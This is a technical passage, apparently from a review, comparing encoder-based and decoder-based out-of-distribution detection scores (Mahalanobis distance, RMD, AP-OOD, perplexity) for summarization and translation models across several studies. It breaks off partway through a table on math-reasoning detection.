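To look for an explanation in the vocabulary, Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from each collection, including the training data, and counted how many of the distinct words in each test set also occur in the training sample. The legal texts have the highest share, at 48.8%, compared with 45.4% for in-domain sentences held out of training. On a combined measure that also covers sequences of two to four words, the legal texts score 7.7 and the held-out sentences 8.3, while no other set exceeds 5.1. They say only that this similarity "might contribute" to the low AUROCs.

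The same measure roughly predicts how detectable the other sets are. IT, the Koran, subtitles and MTNT have an overlap of 4.0 or less, and their RMD AUROCs are all above 0.92 on both sides. The medical texts and the three WMT sets have an overlap between 4.3 and 5.1, and their AUROCs range from 0.786 to 0.866.

The origin of the training data makes the explanation more convincing. According to *Translation Task*, WMT's description of its data, the 2015 training text came mainly from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, with an additional United Nations corpus for French and English. Europarl supplied about 50 million words per language, compared with 3 million from a corpus of news commentary. The legal texts have a similar origin, since *Integrating Translation Memories into Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022) describes the English-French legal collection in OPUS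 as European Union legislation.

Official European texts may resemble one another even across subjects. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German-English model only on documents from the European Medicines Agency and tested it on other OPUS domains. About 9% of the words in the legal texts were new to the model, compared with 18% to 20% in the IT, Koran and subtitle texts. The model also translated the legal texts better than the other three.

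The Google model also handled its legal texts well. Its translations of them had an average BLEURT score of 0.781, the highest of any set, including the held-out in-domain sentences. The legal texts are OOD by origin, but their language is close to that of the training data. Accepting them would be the right decision for a system meant to avoid bad translations.

Plain MD detects the legal texts at near-chance level, scoring 0.511 on the input side and 0.482 on the output side. Subtracting the background distance lowers the scores below chance. Legal sentences are thus about as far from the in-domain centre as ordinary in-domain sentences, but probably farther from the background web text, which lowers their RMD.

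### Changing the background text

Ren and colleagues also repeated the translation test with a different background. They replaced the ParaCrawl sentences with sentences cut from C4 documents, and fitted the background Gaussians and classifiers again. (C4 is an English corpus, which suggests that the model translated from English into French.)

They found the results very similar and concluded that the method is not particularly sensitive to the choice of background. This is fair for the general level of detection. With input RMD, for example, the AUROC changes by no more than 0.050 on any set except the legal texts, where it falls from 0.389 to 0.269. They also claim that both backgrounds rank the datasets in the same order, which is only roughly true. On input RMD, IT drops from second to fourth most unusual, and newstest2014 moves above the medical texts.

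The comparison between the two sides is more fragile. The table gives averages over the eight sets other than law:

| Score | Background | Average AUROC, input | Average AUROC, output | Sets where input leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | None | 0.714 | 0.792 | 0 of 8 |
| RMD | ParaCrawl | 0.899 | 0.890 | 7 of 8 |
| RMD | C4 sentences | 0.911 | 0.911 | 6 of 8 |
| Binary logits | ParaCrawl | 0.911 | 0.875 | 8 of 8 |
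| Binary logits | C4 sentences | 0.914 | 0.916 | 3 of 8 |

With C4 sentences as the background, the input side loses its average advantage. Under RMD, it still leads slightly on six sets, but the output side's leads on the medical and IT texts offset this. With binary logits, the output side is now ahead on five of these eight sets and also on the legal texts. Most of the change comes from the output classifier, whose average rises from 0.875 to 0.916, while the input classifier's average barely changes.

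The input side's apparent advantage in translation may therefore be due as much to ParaCrawl as to the encoder. Ren and colleagues did not run a similar test for summarization, so the effect of the background data on the RMD and binary logits results there is unknown. The output side's large lead with plain MD on the news sets does not depend on the background data.

### Perplexity and other baselines

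Perplexity, which also comes from the decoder, detects domain shift far worse than either embedding. The table below compares perplexity and other output-based baselines with output MD on the summarization datasets.

| Test set | Perplexity | Average token probability | Energy score | Dropout ensemble, 10 runs | NLI score | Output MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.424 | 0.343 | 0.460 | 0.497 | 0.440 | 0.944 |
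| Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.616 | 0.592 | 0.774 | 0.469 | 0.933 |
| Reddit TIFU | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.709 | 0.985 |
| ForumSum | 0.800 | 0.715 | 0.899 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.973 |
| SAMSum | 0.851 | 0.826 | 0.981 | 0.956 | 0.743 | 0.985 |

The energy score uses the decoder's raw scores for all possible next tokens, before the decoder converts them to probabilities. For the dropout ensemble, Ren and colleagues left dropout on, which randomly disables parts of the network and normally operates only during training. They generated several summaries for each article and averaged the perplexities. The NLI score comes from a separate model that judges whether the article supports the summary.

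None of these baselines does better than chance on CNN/DailyMail. The summarizer was more confident about CNN and Daily Mail articles than about BBC articles in about 58% of pairs. One reason may be that it copies text from the articles, and copied words are probably easy for the model to predict even when the source is unfamiliar. In the study's appendix, the three CNN/DailyMail summaries with the best combination of low perplexity and low output RMD take much of their text from the article. The headlights summary repeats the article's opening sentence almost word for word, changing "An Alberta student" to "A Canadian student".

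The dropout ensemble is the strongest baseline on most sets, but it has to run the model ten times. With five runs, its AUROC is at most 0.012 lower. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found ensembles unreliable. When they gave French sentences to an English-to-German translation model, most ensemble scores fell below chance, while the Mahalanobis distance still worked.

In translation, perplexity scores only 0.657 on its best set, the Koran, and 0.633 on MTNT. It is close to chance on the three WMT sets (0.494 to 0.570) and well below chance on law (0.392), medicine (0.363), subtitles (0.359) and IT (0.343). The model was usually more confident about an IT sentence than about an in-domain one, although its IT translations were worse, with an average BLEURT score of 0.588 against 0.674. Reversing the sign would not help, because the score would then fail on the Koran and MTNT.

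Ren and colleagues also tried two systems that estimate translation quality without a human reference. COMET is a large language model fine-tuned on human ratings, and Prism uses the perplexity of a separate translation model trained on 39 languages. Their AUROCs range from 0.435 to 0.724. Both systems are designed to detect bad translations rather than unfamiliar text, so these scores are not necessarily a fault.

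Short sentences might explain some of the low perplexities, since short, formulaic text may be easy to predict. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reports average sentence lengths for the German-English versions of these domains of about 8 words for subtitles, 9 for IT and 13 for medicine, but over 20 for law and the Koran. But length cannot be the whole explanation, since Hofmann and colleagues later obtained an AUROC of 0.913 on IT from the perplexity of a newly trained model.

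## Does that ranking hold when models, fitting data and pooling change?

The ranking holds only in part. Hofmann and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reran both test cases. In summarization, the output side did better than the input side with RMD, but not with MD or binary logits. In translation, the two sides did equally well. Their own detector, which weights tokens unequally, reverses the original ranking in both tasks when trained without background text. On other models and datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that encoder states usually worked better than decoder states.

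### The repeated experiments

Hofmann and colleagues extracted 100,000 in-domain embeddings per task and repeated each measurement on five splits of the data. The table shows the average AUROC over the four summarization and eight translation sets that both studies used, so the Google averages leave out ForumSum and MTNT.

| Task | Score | Google study, input | Google study, output | 2026 study, input | 2026 study, output |
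|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | MD | 0.855 | 0.962 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Summarization | RMD | 0.939 | 0.979 | 0.933 | 0.975 |
| Summarization | Binary logits | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Translation | MD | 0.694 | 0.753 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Translation | RMD | 0.830 | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
| Translation | Binary logits | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.848 |

The RMD results for summarization agree closely with the Google study's. On CNN/DailyMail, Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.934 on the output side and 0.814 on the input side, compared with 0.958 and 0.828 in the Google study. The output side was also higher on Newsroom, at 0.974 compared with 0.917. These gaps between output and input are many times larger than the standard deviation across data splits, which is at most 0.007 on the two news sets.

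With binary logits, both sides are so close to 1.0 that their order has little practical meaning. The input side leads slightly on CNN/DailyMail, as it did in the Google study, and the output side no longer leads on Newsroom. With MD, the output side previously led by about 0.11 but is now behind.

In translation, the input side no longer has a clear lead. With RMD, it is ahead on five of the eight sets, but the largest gap is 0.014 and favours the output side. With binary logits, the input side led by 0.029 on average in the Google study, but the averages now differ by less than 0.001. Both studies used ParaCrawl as the background, so ParaCrawl alone does not produce an input lead. The new model or the different training run must also matter.

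The AUROCs on individual translation sets changed far more than the gaps between input and output. Input RMD on the medical texts fell from 0.840 to 0.672, and output RMD from 0.845 to 0.662. Subtracting the background improved detection on every set except law in the Google study, but in the 2026 study it also made detection worse on IT and medicine. On IT, input MD reached 0.933 and input RMD 0.882. But the input and output AUROCs still rose and fell together, and RMD again ranked the legal texts as more familiar than the in-domain sentences, with AUROCs of 0.301 for input and 0.304 for output.

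The standard deviations probably understate the uncertainty in translation. The perplexity AUROC on IT has a standard deviation of 0.00 percentage points over the five runs, which suggests that all five used the same translation model and translations. The standard deviations would then reflect variation from the fitting and test samples, but not from retraining the translation model. The differences between the two studies suggest that retraining matters a good deal.

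### Why did output MD fail on CNN and Daily Mail articles?

On CNN/DailyMail, the AUROC of output MD fell from 0.944 in the Google study to 0.627 in the 2026 study. In 1,000 random pairs of a BBC article and a CNN or Daily Mail article, the score would misorder 56 pairs at the Google study's AUROC and 373 at the 2026 study's. The drop was much smaller on Newsroom (0.933 to 0.874) and smaller still on Reddit stories and SAMSum conversations (about 0.015 each). The AUROC of input MD rose slightly on all four datasets.

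A different summarizer is an unlikely cause, because the two copies of PEGASUS seem to behave similarly on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Among the other scores, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.424 on this set in one study and 0.417 in the other, and output RMD differs by only 0.024.

The larger number of fitting examples is also a weak explanation. Ren and colleagues fitted each summarization Gaussian on 10,000 examples, already well above the 1,024 dimensions of PEGASUS embeddings, and a larger sample should estimate the same Gaussian more precisely. The input side had the same increase in data without any loss.

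The most plausible cause is the kind of text used to fit the output Gaussian. Ren and colleagues used reference summaries. Hofmann and colleagues probably used the model's own summaries of BBC articles. They don't say so outright, but their formula doesn't include a reference.

Fitting the Gaussian to the model's own summaries could make the distance worse at separating defective summaries from ordinary ones. Suppose again that, along a single direction, human references are centred at 0, the model's ordinary summaries are at 1, a repetitive summary is at 2, and the variance is 1. A Gaussian fitted to the references gives the ordinary summary an MD of 1 and the repetitive one an MD of 4, a difference of 3. If the Gaussian is fitted to the model's own summaries instead, it is centred at 1, the MDs are 0 and 1, and the difference is only 1. Defects that are common in the model's BBC summaries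 would also widen the fitted Gaussian, which would lower their MD further.

This explanation is still a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why results worsened so much more on CNN/DailyMail than on Newsroom, which also consists of news. The model may copy more from CNN and Daily Mail articles than from the others, but neither study measured this.

The nearest-neighbour scores also conflict. On CNN/DailyMail, the Google study's version reached 0.887 on the input side and 0.860 on the output side, whereas the 2026 version reached 0.543 and 0.742. The type of summary cannot fully explain this, because most of the difference is on the input side, where reference summaries are not used. The two versions may have used different settings.

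If Hofmann and colleagues did fit on decoded summaries, their output RMD does not compare human writing with machine writing. The output side still beat the input side by 0.120 on CNN/DailyMail, so its lead would not depend on that comparison. This would count against Ren and colleagues' suggestion that poor summaries stand out because they look unlike human references. Hofmann and colleagues have released their code, so it would be easy to test this by refitting the same detector on reference summaries.

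### Why did perplexity start to work in translation?

The other large conflict concerns the perplexity baseline. These are its AUROCs on the translation sets:

| Test set | Google study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 |
| newsdiscussdev2015 | 0.496 | 0.728 |
| newsdiscusstest2015 | 0.494 | 0.734 |
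| newstest2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 |
| Average | 0.459 | 0.723 |

A reversed sign in one of the studies would not explain the difference. It would change the Google study's 0.343 on IT to 0.657, but it would also change its 0.657 on the Koran to 0.343, which is further from the 2026 value of 0.718.

Ren and colleagues trained their translation model for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000, both with a batch size of 1,024. If a batch counts sentence pairs, Ren's model processed about 2 billion pairs and Hofmann's about 100 million. On a corpus the size of the previous year's English-French workshop data, which has 40.8 million pairs, this would be about 50 passes for Ren's model and 2.5 for Hofmann's. The longer training may have made Ren's model overconfident on the short, formulaic strings common in software manuals and subtitles. Neither study tested this,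 and the models also differ in their optimizers and perhaps in how they searched for the best translation.

Factors other than training length can also reverse a confidence score. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained two versions of mBART, a multilingual translation model, for 100,000 updates each, one to translate English into Russian and the other English into German. They then gave both models French sentences. A confidence score based on the average token probability detected the French with an AUROC of 0.87 in the Russian model and 0.37 in the German one. The German model often copied the French source into its output and assigned the copies high probability. IT texts may also lead to copying, since they contain product names and commands that stay the same in translation. It is unknown whether the Google model did this.

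Hofmann and colleagues attribute the good result to translation itself. A source sentence has few acceptable translations, so a model should be confident unless it lacks knowledge. An article has many acceptable summaries, so even a competent summarizer spreads its probability over several wordings. This is reasonable, but by the same reasoning perplexity should have worked better in translation than in summarization in the Google study. It worked worse, averaging 0.459 for translation and 0.712 for the four shared summarization sets.

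The 2026 model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, scores lower than perplexity on IT (0.749 against 0.913) but higher on the Koran (0.860 against 0.718). A developer who chose between the two measures using one of these datasets could easily pick the wrong measure for the other.

### How attention pooling works

Averaging over tokens can hide an anomaly. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. Every in-domain text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The tokens are easy to tell apart, but both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so a score computed only from the average, such as MD, cannot tell them apart.

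Their detector, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with *attention pooling*. It builds on the form of MD that has one term per direction. Write $v_j$ for the $j$-th direction, scaled by one over the standard deviation of the training embeddings along it. Then

$$\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(v_j^T z - v_j^T \mu\right)^2$$

Because $z$ is the average of the token states $h_i$, the quantity $v_j^T z$ is the average of the tokens' positions along the direction, $v_j^T h_i$. Each of the $L$ tokens has a weight of $1/L$. Attention pooling gives token $i$ a weight that depends on its position:

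$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v_j^T h_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\exp(\beta\, v_j^T h_k)} \qquad\qquad s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{ij}\, v_j^T h_i$$

The weights add up to 1, and tokens farther along the direction get larger weights. The number $\beta$ controls how much larger. The detector computes a reference value $m_j$ by the same formula over all tokens of all training texts at once. The score of a new text is the sum of $(s_j - m_j)^2$ over the directions.

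In the toy case, the two tokens of an in-domain text are at 2 and −2 along the direction (1, 1). Their plain average is 0, but attention pooling with $\beta = 1$ gives them weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled value is 1.93. The tokens of an OOD text are both at 0, so any weighting gives 0. The reference value from the training texts is also about 1.93. An in-domain text therefore has a distance of about 0 and an OOD text about 3.7.

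The detector has to find useful directions itself. It starts with arbitrary vectors $v_j$ and adjusts them to make the in-domain distances small. Setting every vector to zero would achieve this perfectly and uselessly, so the training objective also rewards long vectors:

$$\text{average in-domain distance} \;-\; \sum_j \log \lVert v_j \rVert^2$$

The summarization or translation model stays unchanged. In the full version, each direction has several learned vectors, and Hofmann and colleagues chose the numbers to give the detector as many parameters as MD's covariance matrix has entries.

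At $\beta = 0$, every exponential is 1 and every token has a weight of $1/L$ again. If the detector also has as many directions as the embedding has dimensions, and all texts have the same length, the distance formula becomes the MD formula. With texts of different lengths, the two differ slightly because the reference value gives long texts more influence than short ones. A very large $\beta$ puts almost all the weight on the token farthest along each direction.

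However, training at $\beta = 0$ does not necessarily recover MD. In the simplest version, with one vector per direction, each direction contributes $v^T\Sigma v - \log\lVert v\rVert^2$ to the objective. This term is smallest when $v$ points where the training embeddings vary least, and the objective does not prevent several vectors from converging on that direction. In summarization, the detector trained with $\beta = 0$ averaged an AUROC of 0.841 on the input side and 0.847 on the output side, below MD's 0.884 and 0.860. The detector's gains at higher $\beta$ therefore indicate the effect of unequal weights more reliably than its results at $\beta = 0$ indicate MD's performance.

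Hofmann and colleagues found it hard to trace AP-OOD's score to any particular token or small group of tokens, although the toy case may suggest that the method finds a few odd words in a text. They examined the weights on one generated summary from each of the four OOD sets. Different directions attended to different parts of the summary, with no obvious interpretation.

### Which side does attention pooling favour?

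AP-OOD can also train on background text, learning to give in-domain texts small distances and background texts large ones. The next table compares it with the other detectors that Hofmann and colleagues ran on both the input and output sides. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map in-domain embeddings close to a single point, and Deep SAD extends this method with background examples.

| Detector | Background text in training | Summarization, input | Summarization, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
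|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | No | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Nearest neighbour | No | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Deep SVDD | No | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| AP-OOD | No | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| RMD | Yes | 0.933 | 0.975 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
| Binary logits | Yes | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.847 | 0.848 |
| Deep SAD | Yes | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.864 | 0.719 |
| AP-OOD | Yes | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.883 | 0.875 |

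Without background text, AP-OOD detects unfamiliar articles better from the input and unfamiliar sentences better from the output, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues concluded for each task. On CNN/DailyMail, it reaches 0.975 from the input, compared with 0.690 for MD. The article's token states therefore contain a strong signal that MD misses by averaging them and fitting a single Gaussian. In translation, the output works better on five of the eight sets, by as much as 0.08 on newstest2014 and newsdiscussdev2015, while the input works better on IT, medicine and law.

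With background text, the input and output sides are almost equal in summarization, and the input side is slightly ahead in translation. The only large gap among the trained detectors is for Deep SAD in translation, where its output AUROC of 0.719 is 0.145 below its input AUROC. That is only slightly above Deep SVDD's output AUROC of 0.692, so the background sentences hardly helped Deep SAD there. Binary logits and AP-OOD both performed well on the same decoder states, so the problem is probably how Deep SAD was trained rather than the states.

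The choice of $\beta$ alone can change which side is ahead. Hofmann and colleagues varied it in summarization while leaving the number of directions unchanged. On CNN/DailyMail, the AUROCs without background training were:

| $\beta$ | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.668 | 0.777 |
| 0.03 | 0.891 | 0.547 |
| 0.25 | 0.978 | 0.914 |
| 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.934 |
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 0.933 |

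On this set, the input side performs best at $\beta = 0.25$ and is 0.135 lower at $\beta = 2$, while the output side barely changes between 0.5 and 2. As a result, a clear input lead at 0.25 becomes a clear output lead at 2. Averaged over all four sets, the input side leads at every value from 0.25 upwards, though by only 0.001 at 2.

Hofmann and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of directions by how well the detector separated in-domain texts from a validation sample of the background data. The results "without background text" therefore still depend partly on background text, which was used to choose these settings but not to train the detector. A user with no background data would have to guess the settings, and the table shows that a poor guess can make the detector much worse.

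A little background text can be enough when the shift is large. With only eight background documents, every trained method except RMD detected Reddit stories and SAMSum conversations almost perfectly from the input. RMD needs at least 1,024 documents to fit its background Gaussian. A larger detector can partly make up for missing background text. When Hofmann and colleagues trained one with 16 times as many parameters as MD on all of XSum, its average input AUROC rose to 0.994. They did not report the same experiment for the output.

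### BART, mBART and T5

Vazhentsev and colleagues computed separate MD scores from the input and output embeddings in three tasks and compared the results with ensembles. They used no background text.

For translation, they used the two mBART models described above, with four kinds of unfamiliar source: English sentences with the words shuffled, French sentences, transcripts of audiobooks, and Reddit comments. For summarization, they used the small version of BART, another pre-trained encoder-decoder model. They trained separate versions on BBC news (XSum), emails with subject lines, film reviews and debate arguments, and tested each on the other three collections and on shuffled text. For question answering, they used a small T5 model already trained for the task. They treated each of two sets of English questions as in-domain and tested against Russian questions, shuffled questions and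 questions from another dataset.

The table gives average AUROCs and the number of times each MD score beat the best of 14 ensemble scores. This is a demanding standard because the best ensemble score varies from test to test, and a user would not know in advance which one that would be.

| Task | Tests | Encoder MD | Decoder MD | Encoder beats best ensemble score | Decoder beats best ensemble score |
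|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (mBART) | 8 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 5 | 1 |
| Summarization (BART) | 16 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 15 | 13 |
| Question answering (T5) | 6 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 6 | 4 |

Encoder scores beat decoder scores on every translation test, by 0.06 to 0.27, and on every question-answering test, by 0.13 to 0.30. Vazhentsev and colleagues' finding that density scores often beat ensembles therefore applies in translation mainly to encoder scores. Even for encoder scores, it depends on the model. With the English-Russian model, the best ensemble scores beat encoder MD on French, audiobook transcripts and Reddit comments.

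These encoder leads in translation are much larger than anything in the Google study, and they come from plain MD, the method with which Ren and colleagues found the output side ahead. Shuffled or French sentences are stranger inputs than medical or legal English, so the tests are not equivalent. But the encoder also leads on Reddit comments, by 0.12 in the Russian model and 0.10 in the German one. In the Google model, the output side led by 0.126 with MD on MTNT, which also consists of Reddit comments.

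In summarization, the encoder leads on nine of the 16 tests, the decoder leads on two, and five are ties to two decimals. The decoder's only lead of more than 0.01 comes from the BART model trained on BBC news and tested on film reviews, where the decoder scores 0.95 and the encoder 0.87. This could be a coincidence, but the decoder also leads on all four of this model's tests, by 0.07 to 0.37, under a second density score called robust density estimation. This score compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions and then fits a Gaussian that is less sensitive to outliers. With it, the decoder leads on none of the 12 tests of the other three summarizers.

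The output side's advantage may therefore be due to XSum more than to summarization in general. Both PEGASUS studies trained only on XSum, so their agreement on RMD is not evidence that the advantage extends to other summarization datasets. XSum's one-sentence summaries are unusually uniform, which might give the decoder's states a narrow normal range and make deviations easier to detect. Running RMD on PEGASUS models trained on other summarization datasets would test whether the advantage is specific to XSum.

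Vazhentsev and colleagues also changed the pooling, replacing the average over tokens with the largest value in each dimension. In the English-Russian model, this lowered the encoder's AUROC on audiobook transcripts from 0.86 to 0.63 and raised the decoder's from 0.77 to 0.83, reversing their order. On Reddit comments, both the encoder and decoder did worse, and the encoder stayed ahead. Averaging the last layer was the most reliable choice overall. In question answering, the encoder led under all four combinations of pooling and layers they tried.

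### Models without a separate encoder

Most current language models are decoder-only, so a single network both reads the prompt and writes the answer. Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a small model of this type, Pythia-160M, using five collections that included tweets, clinical notes and company reports. The average AUROC was 0.867 for AP-OOD, 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for MD. They scored only the states for the given text, and the model generated no text, so the experiment does not compare input and output scores.

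Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, proposes analysing a language model's prompt and response together, arguing that detectors that look only at the prompt miss cues in the meaning of the response. Its targets include disguised or dangerous requests as well as unfamiliar subjects, which is a different problem from recognizing that an article comes from another publisher. A detector for encoder-decoder models could similarly take both the encoder and decoder embeddings as input instead of using only one.

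## Why can one side register a shift that the other misses?

The input and output scores lose different information. Averaging the encoder's states removes detail that the decoder can still use, so the output score may detect a shift that the input score misses. The decoder can also turn an unfamiliar source into an ordinary-looking output, which can make the output score miss the shift. Examples of both exist, but none of the studies discussed so far measured how much either effect contributes to the gaps in AUROC.

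### What could a perfect detector do?

Let $H$ be the full list of encoder states for a source text and $G$ the list of decoder states for the output. The decoder gets all its information about the source from $H$. If decoding is deterministic, as with the beam search that Ren and colleagues used for translation, the same source always leads to the same output, and $G$ is a function of $H$, written $G = f(H)$.

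Now take any score $s$ computed from the decoder states. Someone who has only the encoder states can run the decoder and apply the same score:

$$s'(H) = s(f(H))$$

This gives every text the same value as before, so the AUROC is unchanged. The best possible score on $H$ is therefore at least as good as the best possible score on $G$. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the information theory result that processing data cannot add information about its origin. Sampling the output at random does not change the conclusion, because the random choices do not depend on whether the source is in-domain.

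Processing can make relevant information easier to use even while discarding some of it, and the data processing inequality accounts only for the loss. It implies that the raw text contains at least as much information about a shift as the encoder states computed from it, but a simple detector would do badly on raw characters.

It also does not apply to the input embedding $z$, which is the average of the states in $H$. Two articles can have the same average but different token states, and the decoder may produce different summaries for them. $G$ is therefore not a function of $z$, and even the best possible detector on $z$ could perform worse than a detector on the output.

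A toy case from Hofmann and colleagues shows how this might happen. Its in-domain and OOD texts have different tokens but the same average. Suppose a decoder attends to the tokens along the direction (1, 1). For an in-domain text with tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the attention weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted mixture is about (0.96, 0.96). For an OOD text, the weights are equal and the mixture is (0, 0). The decoder's states therefore differ even though the averaged input embeddings are identical. Attention in the decoder can thus partly serve the same function as attention pooling in a detector.

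Fitting a Gaussian weakens the connection further. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and in-domain texts lie close to −1 or 1 in equal numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The fitted Gaussian has its mean at 0, so an OOD text at 0 gets an MD of 0, the lowest possible score. If a later layer takes the absolute value, the in-domain texts all lie near 1 and the same OOD text gets an MD of 100. MD now detects the OOD text, even though the layer discarded the sign. An ideal detector could separate the texts using the original numbers, but it would need the distributions of both in-domain and OOD texts. MD uses only the mean and covariance of in-domain texts, and RMD adds only a background distribution that stands in for the OOD texts.

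The results with attention pooling support this account in summarization. At a threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles, Hofmann and colleagues found that input MD also accepted 92% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and output MD accepted 89%. AP-OOD, which uses attention pooling, accepted 13% from the encoder states and 30% from the decoder states. Detection improved more on the encoder side once the detector could use individual tokens, as expected if averaging had hidden information there. In translation, however, AP-OOD still did better on the output side without background text. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because AP-OOD is not a perfect detector either.

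An article has many more tokens than a sentence, so averaging over tokens might hide more detail in summarization than in translation. That would fit the original ranking by Ren and colleagues. But a longer average also cancels more random variation, which makes a real shift in the mean easier to detect. Comparing the two scores on articles cut to different lengths would show which effect is stronger.

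### Do failed summaries give the shift away?

Ren and colleagues suggest that output density is the better warning signal in summarization because failed summaries look unlike references, but they did not test this explanation.

Their best-known example is the summary "All images are copyrighted", which they describe as a common failure on CNN articles. The model produced it for the story of the man in the creek and for an article about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp in his packet, and raters gave it 1 out of 5 both times. In a third failure, the model summarized an article about the hurried timeline of a pregnancy in the television drama *Poldark* by writing that it was all change in the world of Poldark. Raters gave this summary a 2; it is fluent and on topic but contains almost no information.

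Ren and colleagues selected these three because they had the highest combination of perplexity and output RMD among the CNN and Daily Mail examples. They therefore show that the combined score can find bad summaries, but not how often output RMD alone finds them or whether the input score would have flagged the same articles.

The explanation also doesn't easily account for the copyright notice, a stock phrase that the model may have learned from BBC picture galleries in its fine-tuning data. If so, the notice is a failed summary that looks like a reference summary, and only the source's influence on the decoder states could make its embedding unusual.

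A rough calculation shows that failed summaries cannot explain the output side's lead on CNN and Daily Mail articles by themselves. Suppose a share $f$ of the summaries failed and all of these had larger distances than any BBC summary, while the rest were indistinguishable from BBC summaries. The AUROC would then be

$$f + \frac{1-f}{2}$$

To reach the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues measured for output MD, $f$ would have to be about 0.89. If 89% of the summaries had failed, with a rating of 1 or 2, the average rating could be at most 2.3, even if all the others got a 5. The actual average was 3.1, so many of the summaries that output MD ranked as unusual must have been acceptable. Output MD also had almost no correlation with the human ratings within this dataset.

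Copying from the article might also explain a high output RMD, but it doesn't always produce one. One summary, about injured Bayern Munich players, ends with two copied sentences, including a photo caption with the word "(right)" still in it, yet it was among the summaries with the lowest combination of perplexity and output RMD. A third possibility is that the decoder states carry over features of the unfamiliar article, whatever the quality of the summary.

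Failed summaries could be a larger part of the explanation for the SAMSum chat conversations, where the average rating was only 1.9. The input scores also detect the shift almost perfectly there, so the output scores add little.

### Fluent translations of something else

A translation model can produce a wrong translation in its usual style. Müller and colleagues gave their medical German-English model a short sentence meaning "But be subtle about it," and it wrote a sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment, including a reference to section 5.2. The source is plainly unfamiliar, but the output is standard medical prose, so a Gaussian fitted to the embeddings of medical translations might well give it a small distance.

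Their explanation is that a neural translation model is a language model of the target language that also receives a representation of the source. Older statistical systems had to cover every part of the source, but nothing in a neural model's design forces it to do so. When the representation lies outside the range seen in training, the model may in effect ignore it and produce text that is probable in its training domain.

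To find out how often this happens, the study's main author judged 100 sentence pairs per domain without knowing which system had produced the translations. He saw the source when rating adequacy but only the translation when rating fluency, and counted a translation as a *hallucination* if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. Hallucinations made up 2% of the translations on medical text and an average of 35% on IT, the Koran, law and subtitles. Human translations mixed into the sample were also counted as hallucinations 2% of the time, both on medical text and on the other domains, which gives a rough idea of the error in the judgements. A statistical system trained on the same medical data hallucinated in only 4% of cases on the unfamiliar domains, because its failures tended to be broken sentences rather than fluent ones.

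*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports similar rates with the same definition, also on German-English data from OPUS. Hallucinations made up 33–35% of translations outside the training domain and 1–2% within it, depending on how the model was trained. *Progressive Translation* (2023) repeated the evaluation with two annotators. The version of its method with the higher BLEU score hallucinated about as often as the other version, or more often. Better average quality therefore does not necessarily mean fewer unrelated translations.

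These rates are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from small models trained on narrow data. Even the Google translation model probably hallucinated much less. On the Koran, its worst test set, it scored 12.9 BLEU, while the medical model scored 1.1 (the language pairs and test sentences differ, so the comparison is rough). The medical model's low scores also came from its narrow training rather than from difficult test sentences. When Müller and colleagues trained the same type of model on all five domains, average BLEU on the four non-medical ones rose from 11.7 to 35.4.

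If the output score missed shifts mainly because some translations are fluent but unrelated to the source, it should fall furthest behind the input score where the translations are worst. The Google results show no clear pattern of this kind. On the Koran, the output score is slightly behind with RMD but well ahead with MD. A better test would collect translations that annotators judged fluent but unrelated, and compare their output distances with those of adequate translations from the same domain. Low distances for the unrelated translations would confirm that the output score can miss a shift because of them.

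### When different questions have the same answer

Some tasks leave little room for the output to vary. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give four problems from algebra, geometry, number theory and precalculus whose answers are all "1". They call this convergence of outputs from different domains *pattern collapse*.

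The answers to a set of algebra problems contained 5,234 tokens, but only 107 different ones. By comparison, 5,000 tokens of translations contained 1,832 different tokens, and 5,000 tokens of summaries contained 1,970. Even math answers with different values share most of their tokens, because numbers consist of the same ten digits and a few symbols.

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL, on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. The near-OOD sets were five other collections of word problems, and the far-OOD sets were five branches of a harder collection called MATH. They compared their own trajectory score with the MD of the input embedding and the MD of the output embedding. The table gives average AUROCs.

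| Model | OOD sets | Input MD | Output MD | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
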